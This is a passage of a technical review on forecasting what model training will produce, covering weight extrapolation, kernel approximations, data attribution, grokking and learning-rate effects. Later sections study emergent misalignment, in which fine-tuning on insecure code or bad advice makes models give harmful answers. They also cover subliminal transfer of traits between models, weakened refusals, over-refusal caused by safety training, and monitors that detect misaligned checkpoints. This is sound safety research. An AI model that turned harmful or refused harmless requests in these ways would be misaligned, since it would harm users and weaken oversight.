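The size of the steps may be part of the answer. For a weight matrix 2,048 wide, the random starting entries of LoRA's first thin matrix are typically about 1/√2048 in size. The other thin matrix starts at zero, and Adam's first step moves each of its entries by about η. At rank 8, this changes each entry of the full matrix by about η√(8/2048), or η/16, whereas Adam would change it by about η in standard fine-tuning. Many LoRA implementations also divide the product of the thin matrices by their rank. This makes the steps smaller at higher ranks, which would fit the larger savings there.

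If this explanation is right, Fast Forward mostly makes up for a low learning rate. Rahamim and colleagues used rates between 0.000005 and 0.00004, whereas people often use 0.0001 or more with LoRA. They also used the same rate for all four models on each dataset. Comparing Fast Forward with ordinary LoRA at its best learning rate would show how much of the saving remains. Trying Fast Forward in standard fine-tuning at a much lower rate would also test the explanation.

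### Extrapolating preference training

ExPO extrapolates once, after training has finished. Zheng and colleagues introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024). It starts from two versions of a language model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after further training on human preferences between answers. It then continues along the line between them:

θ_new = θ_pref + α(θ_pref − θ_SFT)

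With α = 0.5, the weights move a further half of the distance that preference training moved them. Zheng and colleagues choose α by trying several values and scoring each resulting model's answers to held-out prompts with a reward model, which estimates how much people would like an answer. This requires generating answers but no further training.

The ExPO paper reports that extrapolating the weights of a model trained for only 20% of the usual preference-training steps could make it outperform the fully trained one. ExPO also improved the scores of published models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights on two tests of how well they answer users' questions.

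If α is 0.5 in ExPO, n/m is also 0.5, so the jump is less noisy than the same amount of real training would be. This helps to explain why ExPO can work without retraining. But the method amplifies everything that preference training changed. If that training also made the model's answers longer, extrapolation may make them longer still, and a reward model that favours long answers would not penalise this.

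### Obstacles in large-scale training

Several of these methods take little compute to run on small models. NiNo adds less than 0.5% to the training time of a transformer with 7 million weights. Memory is a greater problem for larger models. For a model with 70 billion weights, five checkpoints take up 700 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A training cluster can store that much, but NiNo's graph network also computes 128 numbers for each weight. Holding them all at once would take about 18 terabytes, so one would have to process the model in parts. Knyazev and colleagues suggest spreading this work over several processors.

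Learning-rate schedules also make forecasting harder. Knyazev and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each task but kept it constant during training, whereas large runs usually lower it towards the end. One common schedule lowers it from its peak to zero along half a cosine wave, so it averages 82% of the peak in the first half of the run and 18% in the second. Even if the weights kept moving in the same direction, a line fitted to the first half would overestimate the movement in the second half by a factor of 4.5. A forecaster can correct for this if it is given the schedule, but one trained on runs at a constant rate would not do so automatically.

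A constant learning rate also makes the baseline easier to beat, because lowering the rate late in training reduces noise and usually lowers the loss. Averaging checkpoints has a similar effect and needs no forecaster. In *Stop Wasting My Time!*, Kaddour averaged the latest few end-of-epoch checkpoints, which saved up to about 68 GPU hours when training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Extra-Merge did better than such averages by extrapolating from them. A forecaster should therefore have to beat both a well-chosen learning-rate schedule and a plain average.

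Most of the evidence comes from small models. The largest language model in the NiNo tests had 111 million weights, and the tests of Fast Forward and ExPO on models with billions of weights covered only fine-tuning. The most predictable weights in the Pythia models were also a tiny share of the total. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists faster training among the uses of methods that generate weights, but still describes scaling to large models as an open question.

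## Can the effect of training data be computed before the run?

Weight forecasting needs the first part of a run to predict the rest. Under a first-order approximation, the effect of training data can be computed before the run, because the output gradients at the starting weights determine how each training example would change every output. These predictions are accurate for one small step and for some short fine-tuning runs. For longer runs, the most accurate method starts from a completed run and predicts how different data would have changed its result.

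### One step on one example

Suppose a network takes one gradient step on example A, with half the squared error as its loss. The output for another example B changes by

Δf(B) ≈ η · K(B, A) · (y_A − f(A))

where K is the neural tangent kernel and y_A is the correct answer for A. This follows from the earlier equation for gradient flow.

For example, suppose a network has three weights, a, b and c, and outputs ab for example A and ac for example B. The weights start at a = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 1, and the target for A is 2. The kernel between the examples is bc, or 0.1, and the error on A is 1.9. With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts that one step on A will raise B's output by 0.0019, which is exactly right.

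Suppose training on A continues until its output reaches 2. If the kernel kept its starting values, B's output would rise by 1.9 × 0.1/1.01, or 0.19. Under gradient flow it rises by 0.60, so a fixed kernel misses most of the transfer. Training increases b, which raises the kernel between the examples from 0.1 to 1.25. Each correction to A then changes the shared weight a more, and so changes B's output more.

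One remedy is to recompute the gradients during training. A method called TracIn does this at saved checkpoints. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), which applies it to reinforcement learning of language models, gives the formula

score of an example = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(example; θₜ) · ∇L(validation set; θₜ)

Adding up the small steps in this way for the three-weight network gives the correct 0.60. But the calculation needs the weights along the path, so we can use it only to explain a run that has already happened.

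We also can't work out what would happen without an example by adding up its contributions to the training steps. Suppose a model has one weight, which is also its output, and trains from 0 on two identical examples with target 1. Each example's contributions add up to half of the change in the weight. But if we remove one example, training on the other still brings the output to 1.

### Predicting how long fine-tuning will take

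Zancato, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Training Time Without Training*, used a fixed kernel to forecast the loss curve of a fine-tuning run. For squared error and full-batch gradient descent with small steps, the loss of the linearised model after t steps is

L(t) = Σₖ pₖ e^(−2ηλₖt)

Here λₖ is an eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at the pretrained weights, and pₖ is the squared size of the initial error along the matching pattern.

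The earlier example with two training points has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and its initial squared error of 10 splits into 8 along the first pattern and 2 along the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls to 1% of its starting value after about 150 steps. It would take 77 steps if the whole error lay along the first pattern and 230 if it lay along the second. The condition number that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used to compare tasks is the same in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the labels.

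With cross-entropy loss there is generally no such formula, so Zancato and colleagues solved the equations numerically and added a noise term for SGD. They tracked the network's outputs on the training images instead of its weights. For 750 images and five classes, there are 3,750 outputs to track, while a ResNet-18 has more than 11 million weights.

The method was tested on ResNets pretrained on ImageNet. Each task had five classes with up to 150 images each, and training lasted 150 steps. In 95% of cases, the predicted training time was within 13% of the actual time for gradient descent and within 20% for SGD. Prediction was 30 to 45 times faster than training.

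The definition of training time makes this result look slightly better than it is. Zancato and colleagues measured when the predicted and actual loss curves each came close to their own final values, so a forecast could get the time right and the loss wrong. They found that the two curves sometimes differed, especially with cross-entropy. Errors also grew with the learning rate and were largest on a texture-recognition task, which is quite unlike ImageNet.

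The linearised model predicted the network's outputs much better than its weights. The predicted weights sometimes followed a substantially different path from the real ones, but a forecast of the loss needs only the outputs. The runs were short and the datasets small, so the results don't show that the method would work for a long fine-tuning run of a language model.

### Which answers become more likely

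For language models, we often want to know how training on one answer changes the probability of others. Ren and Sutherland (2025) extended the one-step formula to this case in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates it, the change in the log-probabilities for a prompt x′, after a step on answer y to prompt x, is

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

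G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's scores for the next token. K maps this gradient to a change in scores on the other prompt, and A converts that into a change in log-probabilities. The error is proportional to η².

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses the formula to study why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. If the kernel between a harmful prompt and a similar-looking harmless one is large, training the model to refuse the first also makes it more likely to refuse the second. The analysis covers only the first token of the reply, because later tokens depend on the ones before them.

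Ren and Sutherland also used the formula to explain a side effect of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answer can become less likely along with the rejected one. They call the cause the squeezing effect. Suppose a model chooses among four answers and takes one training step that lowers the probability of the least likely one. In the table, each score has its own weight and the learning rate is 1.

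| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | 80% |
| Second | 20% | 14% |
| Third | 9% | 5.6% |
| Penalised | 1% | 0.2% |

The penalised answer loses less than one percentage point, but the most likely answer gains ten. Most of this gain comes from the other two answers, which the step didn't target either. This happens because the step raises the score of each answer it didn't penalise in proportion to that answer's current probability.

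If DPO preferred the second answer and rejected the fourth, these side effects would cancel in this simple model, and the preferred answer would become more likely. In real text, the two answers soon diverge, which weakens the kernel between their later positions, so the side effects cancel only partly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is already very unlikely. DPO reduces the gradient for such pairs, but often not by enough to prevent squeezing.

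The framework also explains why some probabilities rise and then fall during supervised fine-tuning. A paraphrase of the training answer first gains probability because it is similar to that answer, then loses probability as the model learns the exact wording. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also defines a score for each token that can identify harmful tokens before an update. These methods mostly predict the direction of a change over one or a few steps, and they don't give the probabilities at the end of a run.

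### Predicting what happens without some of the data

Influence functions estimate how a trained model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, give the classic formula:

influence of example i on output f = ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇Lᵢ

Here ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss at the final weights, and H is the Hessian of the training loss. H⁻¹ accounts for how the other examples constrain the weights. With this sign, and with H summed over all examples, the formula estimates how removing the example would change the output.

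Suppose a model has one weight, which is also its output, and fits the values 1, 2 and 6 by least squares. The weight ends at their mean, 3. The gradient for the value 6 is −3 and H is 3, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower the weight by 1. The weight actually falls by 1.5, to the mean of 1 and 2. A standard correction divides the estimate by 1 − ⅓, which makes it exact here. With thousands of examples, the correction would hardly matter.

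Neural networks are harder because their loss isn't convex and training may not end at a minimum. TRAK simplifies the problem by linearising the trained network around its final weights. The method then

1. treats the output gradients as the inputs to a logistic regression,
2. shortens these gradients with a random projection,
3. applies the known formula for removing an example from a logistic regression, and
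4. averages the results over several networks trained on random parts of the data, then sets the smallest scores to zero.

To justify the projection, Park and colleagues assume that the gradients don't change during training, as in the linear regime.

To test the predictions, five networks were trained on each of 100 random halves of the training data, and the five networks' outputs were averaged for each half. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and real outputs across these halves, averaged over many test examples. A score of 1 means that the predictions rank the halves in the correct order for every test example.

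| Task | Influence functions | TracIn | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-9 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet images, ResNet-18 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Question answering (QNLI), BERT | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

TRAK does much better than the other two, but its correlations are still low. Randomness in training explains part of the shortfall. If this randomness changed a single network's output as much as the choice of data did, even a perfect prediction of the average output would have a correlation of only 0.71 with single networks. Averaging five networks would raise this limit to 0.91, far above TRAK's scores.

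Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that the error from linearising can be as large as the influence being estimated. In a simulated classification task with 200 weights, linearising made the typical influence of an example on its own prediction 60% to 80% too large. The formula for removing an example added almost no further error.

Linearising still kept strong influences separate from weak ones. In the simulation, even relatively weak influences of examples on themselves were about 1.5 times as large as strong influences on unrelated examples, compared with 1.7 times without the approximation. The random projection reduced this separation more. When it kept a quarter of the dimensions, the ratio fell to 0.9, so the two groups overlapped. TRAK can therefore identify the most important examples well but rank the rest poorly. The main theorems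 cover only models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes most modern networks.

### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid linearising the network. They give each training example a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss, so that 1 means the example is present and 0 means it is absent. If one fixes the starting weights, the data order and every other source of chance, the final output is a function F of these data weights. Its first-order expansion is

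F(w) ≈ F(1) + Σᵢ (∂F/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

where F(1) is the output when every example has a weight of 1. MAGIC calculates the derivatives exactly by working backwards through every step of training. They therefore include all the changes in the kernel along the way. The only approximation is that F is linear in the data weights.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by retraining networks after removing a random 1% of the data. The correlation between predicted and real losses was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well. Its accuracy fell as they removed more data, as expected from a first-order expansion.

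In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a ResNet-9 and on a small language model similar to GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories. They also developed SPELL, a method that needs less computation because it estimates the derivatives for many test examples from a limited number of backward passes. The table shows the correlations for 500 test examples.

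| Model and method | 1% of data removed | 5% of data removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-9, SPELL with 100 passes | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned language model, MAGIC | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned language model, SPELL with 100 passes | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The results for MAGIC show that the final loss can be almost linear in the data weights, even for a network that isn't in the linear regime. Most of the error in older methods must then come from how they approximate the training run, because they also assume that the effects of individual examples add up.

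But the TRAK and MAGIC scores aren't directly comparable. Park and colleagues removed half of the data, a much larger change than 1% or 5%, and predicted the average of several networks. MAGIC predicts a single run. Ilyas and Engstrom tested TRAK on their own task, predicting the peculiarities of a single run, which TRAK was not designed to do.

MAGIC also requires the final output to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which it doesn't under many standard training recipes. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of initial training are often enough to fix this, if one treats the resulting weights as the starting point. This fits what Kwok and colleagues found, that training is most sensitive at the very start. That early sensitivity may also be why MAGIC did better on the fine-tuned language model than on the ResNet-9, although the two experiments differ in many other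 ways.

For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so 500 examples would take as much as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. SPELL reduces the computation but loses about half of the correlation. MAGIC also needs a completed run, so it can't forecast the first run on a new dataset. The published tests remove examples at random, so they don't show how well the method would predict the effect of removing a whole topic or adding new data.

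Good predictions of retraining may not be what a developer needs most. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that randomness makes retraining results noisy, so a method that matches them more closely isn't necessarily better at retrieving the relevant documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) adds that the examples that have influenced a model most so far may not be the best ones to train it on next.

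### Predicting unwanted traits

First-order reasoning can also show how a trait might spread through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

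They proved a theorem about a simple version of this process. A teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes a small gradient step Δ_T that lowers some loss, such as one that rewards loving owls. The student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's output on any input x. For squared error, the argument is short:

1. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about ∇f(x)·Δ_T.
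2. The student's step is therefore Δ_S ≈ η (∇f(x)·Δ_T) ∇f(x).
3. The inner product of the two steps is Δ_S·Δ_T ≈ η (∇f(x)·Δ_T)², which can't be negative.

The teacher's step follows the negative gradient of its loss, so the student's step also lowers that loss unless the inner product is zero. The input x does not have to be related to owls.

The earlier model with three weights shows why the shared start matters. Its outputs are w₁ + w₂ for the first input and w₂ + w₃ for the second, and the first output stands for the trait. If the teacher moves from (0, 0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1, 0), its trait rises by 0.2 and its second output rises by 0.1. A student that starts at (0, 0, 0) and copies only the second output ends at (0, 0.05, 0.05), so its trait rises by 0.05. But a student that starts at (0, 0, 1) lowers its second output from 1 to 0.1 to match the teacher, and its trait falls by 0.45.

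In the experiments too, traits generally failed to pass between models with different starting weights. However, the theorem predicts only the direction of the change for one small step, not how strong the trait will become. It doesn't strictly apply to the experiment with the owl-loving teacher, because that teacher got its trait from a prompt and its student trained for many steps.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) forecasts traits in a different way. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text. To find one for a trait such as flattery, Chen, Arditi and colleagues subtract the average activations for answers without the trait from those for answers with it. They then score a training dataset before fine-tuning:

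score = average of (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer) · v

where v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1, and both answers respond to the same prompt. A high score means that the training answers lie further along the trait's direction than what the model would have written.

This score helped predict which datasets would make models more malicious, flattering or prone to making up facts. After fine-tuning, the measured shift along the persona vector had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the trait. This correlation isn't a forecast, because one can measure the shift only after training. Many of the datasets contained deliberately bad answers of graded severity, which makes high correlations easier to reach than with ordinary data.

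Persona vectors rely on linearity in the activations, where moving along one direction strengthens a trait. Such a direction could exist even if the weights followed a sharply curved path and the kernel changed completely, so the success of persona vectors is not evidence that fine-tuning is in the linear regime.

### Forecasting a score from earlier runs

A statistical forecast may be enough if one only needs to know how good a model will become. In *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on completed runs and used them to decide which new runs to stop early. The predictors took as input past accuracy and loss, simple statistics of the weights such as their mean and spread, or learned summaries of whole checkpoints.

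Current accuracy can be a poor guide to final accuracy. In one collection of 192 ResNet-18s, the rank correlation between the two fell from 0.81 at epoch 10 to 0.55 at epoch 50 before it rose again. On the three collections with the widest range of final accuracies, keeping the runs with the highest current accuracy gave a final model that was on average 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the best one available. Predicting final accuracy from the learning curve reduced this gap to 0.5 points, and adding weight statistics reduced it to 0.2. On the six collections of small convolutional networks, choosing by current accuracy already gave a model within about half a point of the best.

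The weight statistics may partly reveal each network's width, which differed between runs and affects accuracy. Städeli and colleagues note that separating the contribution of the weight statistics from that of width would require a predictor that is given the width directly. They tested only image classifiers, and trained each predictor on runs from the same collection as its test runs.

These forecasts don't depend on any kind of linearity, but they require many similar finished runs. A developer also can't use them to work out which training examples to change. That takes a method that connects individual examples to the result, such as MAGIC.

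## Can a smooth path in the weights hide a sudden change in behaviour?

Weights that change steadily can still produce a sudden change in behaviour, because a model converts its internal scores into answers through steep curves and cutoffs. One can often predict such a change by tracking the scores instead of the answers. A change is harder to predict when it is caused by a bend in the path of the weights.

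### Steady scores and sudden answers

Suppose a model can give either an old or a new answer to a question. The logit of the new answer is its score minus the score of the old one, and the probability of the new answer is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). If the logit rises at a constant rate from −6 to 6 over 100 training steps, the probability changes as follows.

| Step | Logit | Probability of the new answer |
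|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 20 | −3.6 | 2.7% |
| 40 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 60 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 80 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 100 | 6.0 | 99.8% |

The probability goes from 10% to 90% in about 37 steps. If the model always gives the answer with the higher score, its answer switches in a single step, at the halfway point.

A straight line through the logits at steps 0 and 20 correctly predicts that the new answer has a probability of 99.8% at step 100, whereas a line through the probabilities at the same two steps predicts 12%. The logits must be read directly because sampling would miss the early movement. In 100 answers sampled at step 0, there is a 78% chance that the new answer never appears.

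Long answers have a similar effect. If an answer needs 20 correct tokens and the errors are independent, raising the accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.99 raises the success rate from about 1% to 82%. At an accuracy of 0.90, close to halfway, the success rate is only 12%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of measures like this one, and that smoother measures show gradual improvement. In this example, the average log-probability per token would show the improvement before the success rate rose much.

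A network can also produce this curve without any probabilities. The earlier network, with output ab and target 1, does so when its weights start at (0.01, 0.01). Under gradient flow, the weights follow a straight line to (1, 1), and the output u obeys du/dt = 2u(1 − u). The output takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1, then only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. The loss falls by 19% in the first 3.5 units. But the logarithm of the output rises at an almost constant rate then, so someone who tracked it could forecast the jump.

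All these forecasts require knowing in advance which answer or quantity to track. They also assume that the trend will continue. It may not if the weights change direction, as they can at the end of the early sensitive period or near late-stage collapse in RLVR.

### A turn during harmful fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a much smaller change. They added a rank-1 LoRA adapter to one layer of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained it on bad medical advice. Such an adapter can only add multiples of one vector to the layer's output, so its direction is easy to follow.

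Within about the first 200 steps, this vector rotated sharply over a short span. The rate of harmful answers did not jump then. However, when Turner and colleagues multiplied the adapter's effect during testing, misalignment rose abruptly around the point in training where the vector rotated. On their account, the rotation sets the harmful direction, and further training lengthens the vector until the harm shows in the model's ordinary answers.

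Multiplying the adapter's effect extrapolates from the starting weights, so it can reveal harm that would otherwise appear only later in training. This works only after the rotation, because an earlier extrapolation would follow the wrong direction and miss the harm.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used the same base model but trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. To measure turning, they took the displacements from each checkpoint to the checkpoints five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine between these displacements is −1 on a straight path and 1 if the path reverses. The cosine spiked near step 200 in the first phase, but the spike did not match the rise in misalignment and did not recur in the later phases. Instead, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

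Noise could explain some of this. The cosine would average about 0 for a random walk without drift and 0.5 for independent jitter around a fixed point, so it can rise just because the drift weakens. Rao and colleagues tried to limit this problem by leaving out very small movements. Their result is a reason to doubt that the rotation is a general warning sign, but it doesn't cleanly refute the idea, because they used different data and compared the spike in a rank-1 run with misalignment scores from a run with larger adapters.

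Forty safe examples also seemed to realign the model and make it resist further harmful training. This resistance largely disappeared when the safe answers were as short as the risky ones.

The scoring method can also make a gradual change look sudden. Rao and colleagues follow Turner and colleagues in counting an answer as misaligned if a judge model rates its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. Suppose the alignment ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, and their average falls steadily from 90 to 30. Halfway through, only 2% of answers are below the alignment cutoff, but by the end 50% are. The average rating would show the trend much earlier.

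### Could one see emergent misalignment coming?

A sudden change in behaviour is hard to predict from the training loss. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both of their runs. In the seven runs with misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which they were not detectably more misaligned than models trained on secure code. Misalignment may have begun earlier, since a small difference could have escaped detection.

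The timing also varied between runs. DeepSeek-V3.1's last safe checkpoint was at step 8 of 40 in both runs, but Qwen3-235B's was at step 24 in one and step 12 in the other. The onset in one run is therefore a poor predictor of the onset in the next, even with the same model and task.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They tracked each model's average activations along seven directions, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They trained a predictor to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from how far the activations had moved, and called a checkpoint dangerous if the rate exceeded 6%.

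On datasets it was not trained on, the predictor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. Predictors based on the training loss or the overall size of the LoRA update missed about half of the dangerous checkpoints.

But this method detects dangerous behaviour rather than forecasting it. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and at a later checkpoint in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps, with checkpoints 10 steps apart. Extrapolating the seven readings and applying the predictor to the result might give earlier warning. The predictor would also need recalibration for some new settings, and it failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

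Some measurements may give an earlier warning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a test for code vulnerabilities rose above its baseline slightly before the broader tests of misalignment did. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied 40 LoRA runs on harmless data, 22 of which weakened the model's refusals. A fixed linear readout of the activations changed before the model began to comply with more harmful requests. To be useful as a warning, such a readout must also distinguish the runs that weakened refusals from the 18 in which the model kept refusing.

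In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations on the test questions to predict, before narrow fine-tuning began, how aligned its answers to each question would be afterwards. This method can identify which questions are at risk of misaligned answers, but not the training step at which the answers will change.

### Grokking

Grokking is an improvement on new data that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. Someone who stopped training when the training loss levelled off would never see it.

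*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay as a late departure from the linear regime. Its main example is the earlier task of learning the square of a weighted sum of D inputs, which takes about D² examples with a fixed kernel but about D with feature learning. When the number of examples is between these two, the network first fits the training data using its random starting features, and its error on new data rises. Its hidden neurons later align with the correct weighted sum, and the error falls.

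They tested this explanation by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A larger constant, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay. A small enough constant removed it, even in a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW to do modular addition.

They also varied how well the starting kernel suited the task, by using the kernel's eigenvectors as the correct answers. When they used the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the network generalised immediately. With the 70th eigenvector it grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised from that amount of data.

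Earlier explanations of grokking relied on weight decay shrinking the weights, but Kumar and colleagues found grokking without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives weight decay a larger role. In its analysis, the network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards one that generalises better, while still fitting the training data. Without weight decay, the change tends to come later and be less sharp. The two accounts are compatible if weight decay is one of several things that can move a network out of the linear regime. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of the weights' size as still unclear.

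*Position* (2025) treats grokking as a consequence of poor initialisation. On this view, one should avoid the delay, for example by starting with smaller weights, rather than wait for the improvement.

One can forecast the risk of grokking before training by comparing the starting kernel with the correct answers. If they match poorly and the network is set up for lazy training, any generalisation is likely to be late. Predicting how late is harder, and Kumar and colleagues give no precise formula for it. If weight decay causes the delay, the inverse relationship described earlier could help to estimate the delay in one run from the delay in another. One can also check whether the kernel is still changing after the training loss has levelled off. If it is, the network's features are still changing too, though not necessarily improving.

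### The edge of stability

Ordinary gradient descent can also leave a smooth path abruptly. The largest curvature S tends to rise until it reaches the edge of stability at about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Each step multiplies the displacement along the direction of largest curvature by 1 − ηS, so above this limit the weights oscillate more and more widely. With η = 0.01 the limit is 200, and at a curvature of 210 the oscillation grows about tenfold in 24 steps.

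Even so, training usually doesn't diverge. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe why. Suppose the weights are displaced by x from their average position w, along the steepest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w) + xS·u + ½x²·∇S(w)

The middle term makes the weights oscillate but averages to zero. The last term doesn't average to zero, because x² is never negative. It pushes the weights towards lower curvature, and the push grows with the oscillation until S falls below 2/η. The oscillation then dies down, S rises again, and the cycle repeats.

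Cohen and colleagues average over these cycles to get a smooth path, which they call the central flow. With one oscillating direction, it is

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²·∇S)

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Its value follows from the requirement that S stay at 2/η.

Suppose the valley from earlier gets steeper downstream, so that the loss is ½x₂x₁² − x₂ and the curvature across the valley floor is x₂. With η = 0.1, x₂ first rises by 0.1 per step, and the path is straight. If x₂ starts at 15, it reaches the limit of 20 after 50 steps. A line fitted to those steps predicts that x₂ will be 30 after 150 steps, but the central flow predicts that it will stay at 20 on average, with σ² = 2. In actual gradient descent, x₂ would cycle around 20 if a little noise kept x₁ from vanishing. This stop can be foreseen by measuring the curvature, which rises steadily towards a known limit,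 but not from the path of the weights alone.

In experiments with several types of network, the central flow stayed close to the real weights over long stretches of training, while gradient flow moved away from them. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss and the size of the oscillations. A network's prediction for a single example could fluctuate wildly under gradient descent while changing smoothly along the central flow. Some sudden changes between checkpoints may therefore be temporary.

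The central flow can't predict individual jumps, because the oscillations are often chaotic when several directions are at the limit. Computing it also requires gradients and curvature all along the path, so it isn't a shortcut. The experiments used the full training set at every step. The predictions were less accurate at very high learning rates and after large spikes in the loss, and errors were more common with cross-entropy loss than with squared error.

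### Lowering the learning rate

A change in the learning rate can make the loss drop suddenly even when the weights have made little progress. In the steepening valley, the oscillation adds ½ × 20 × 2 = 20 to the average loss. Halving the learning rate when x₂ is near 20 makes the factor 1 − ηx₂ almost zero, so the oscillation disappears within a step or two. The average loss then falls by about 20, while x₂ hardly moves.

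Language-model pretraining often uses a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which keeps the learning rate high for most of the run and then lowers it quickly. The loss falls slowly during the stable phase and sharply during the decay. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* attributes the drop to the damping of oscillations caused by random batches. For a straight valley with noise of size s in each of the d − 1 steep directions, the extra loss is about

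(d − 1)·η·s²/2

so it shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. This mechanism doesn't require the curvature to reach 2/η.

The paper tested the valley picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. When the learning rate stayed constant between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens, the loss along the straight line between them was lower in the middle than at either end, as it would be across a valley. When the learning rate decayed over the same stretch, the loss along the line fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second.

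It also suggests which predictions improve during the decay. In a toy language, the model is given a city and must predict a resident's name. At the best solution, a city's contribution to the curvature is 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each name. This is 0 if everyone has the same name and 0.5 if residents are split evenly between two names. Uncertain predictions therefore create the steep sides of the valley. The model mainly learns the predictable names in the stable phase and improves its probabilities for the uncertain ones in the decay phase. If the same holds for real text, much of the sudden drop in loss comes from better-calibrated guesses rather than newly learned facts.

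This change is the easiest to forecast, because developers choose when to lower the learning rate. A line fitted to the loss during the stable phase would miss the drop, but averaging recent checkpoints can estimate it, since averaging removes oscillations just as lowering the learning rate does. Cohen and colleagues likewise compare the loss along the central flow to the loss of averaged weights or the loss after the learning rate has decayed. Developers can also run a short trial decay from a saved checkpoint. If halving the learning rate soon lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.95, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.90 as the rate approaches zero, or lower if the model also makes progress along the valley in the meantime.
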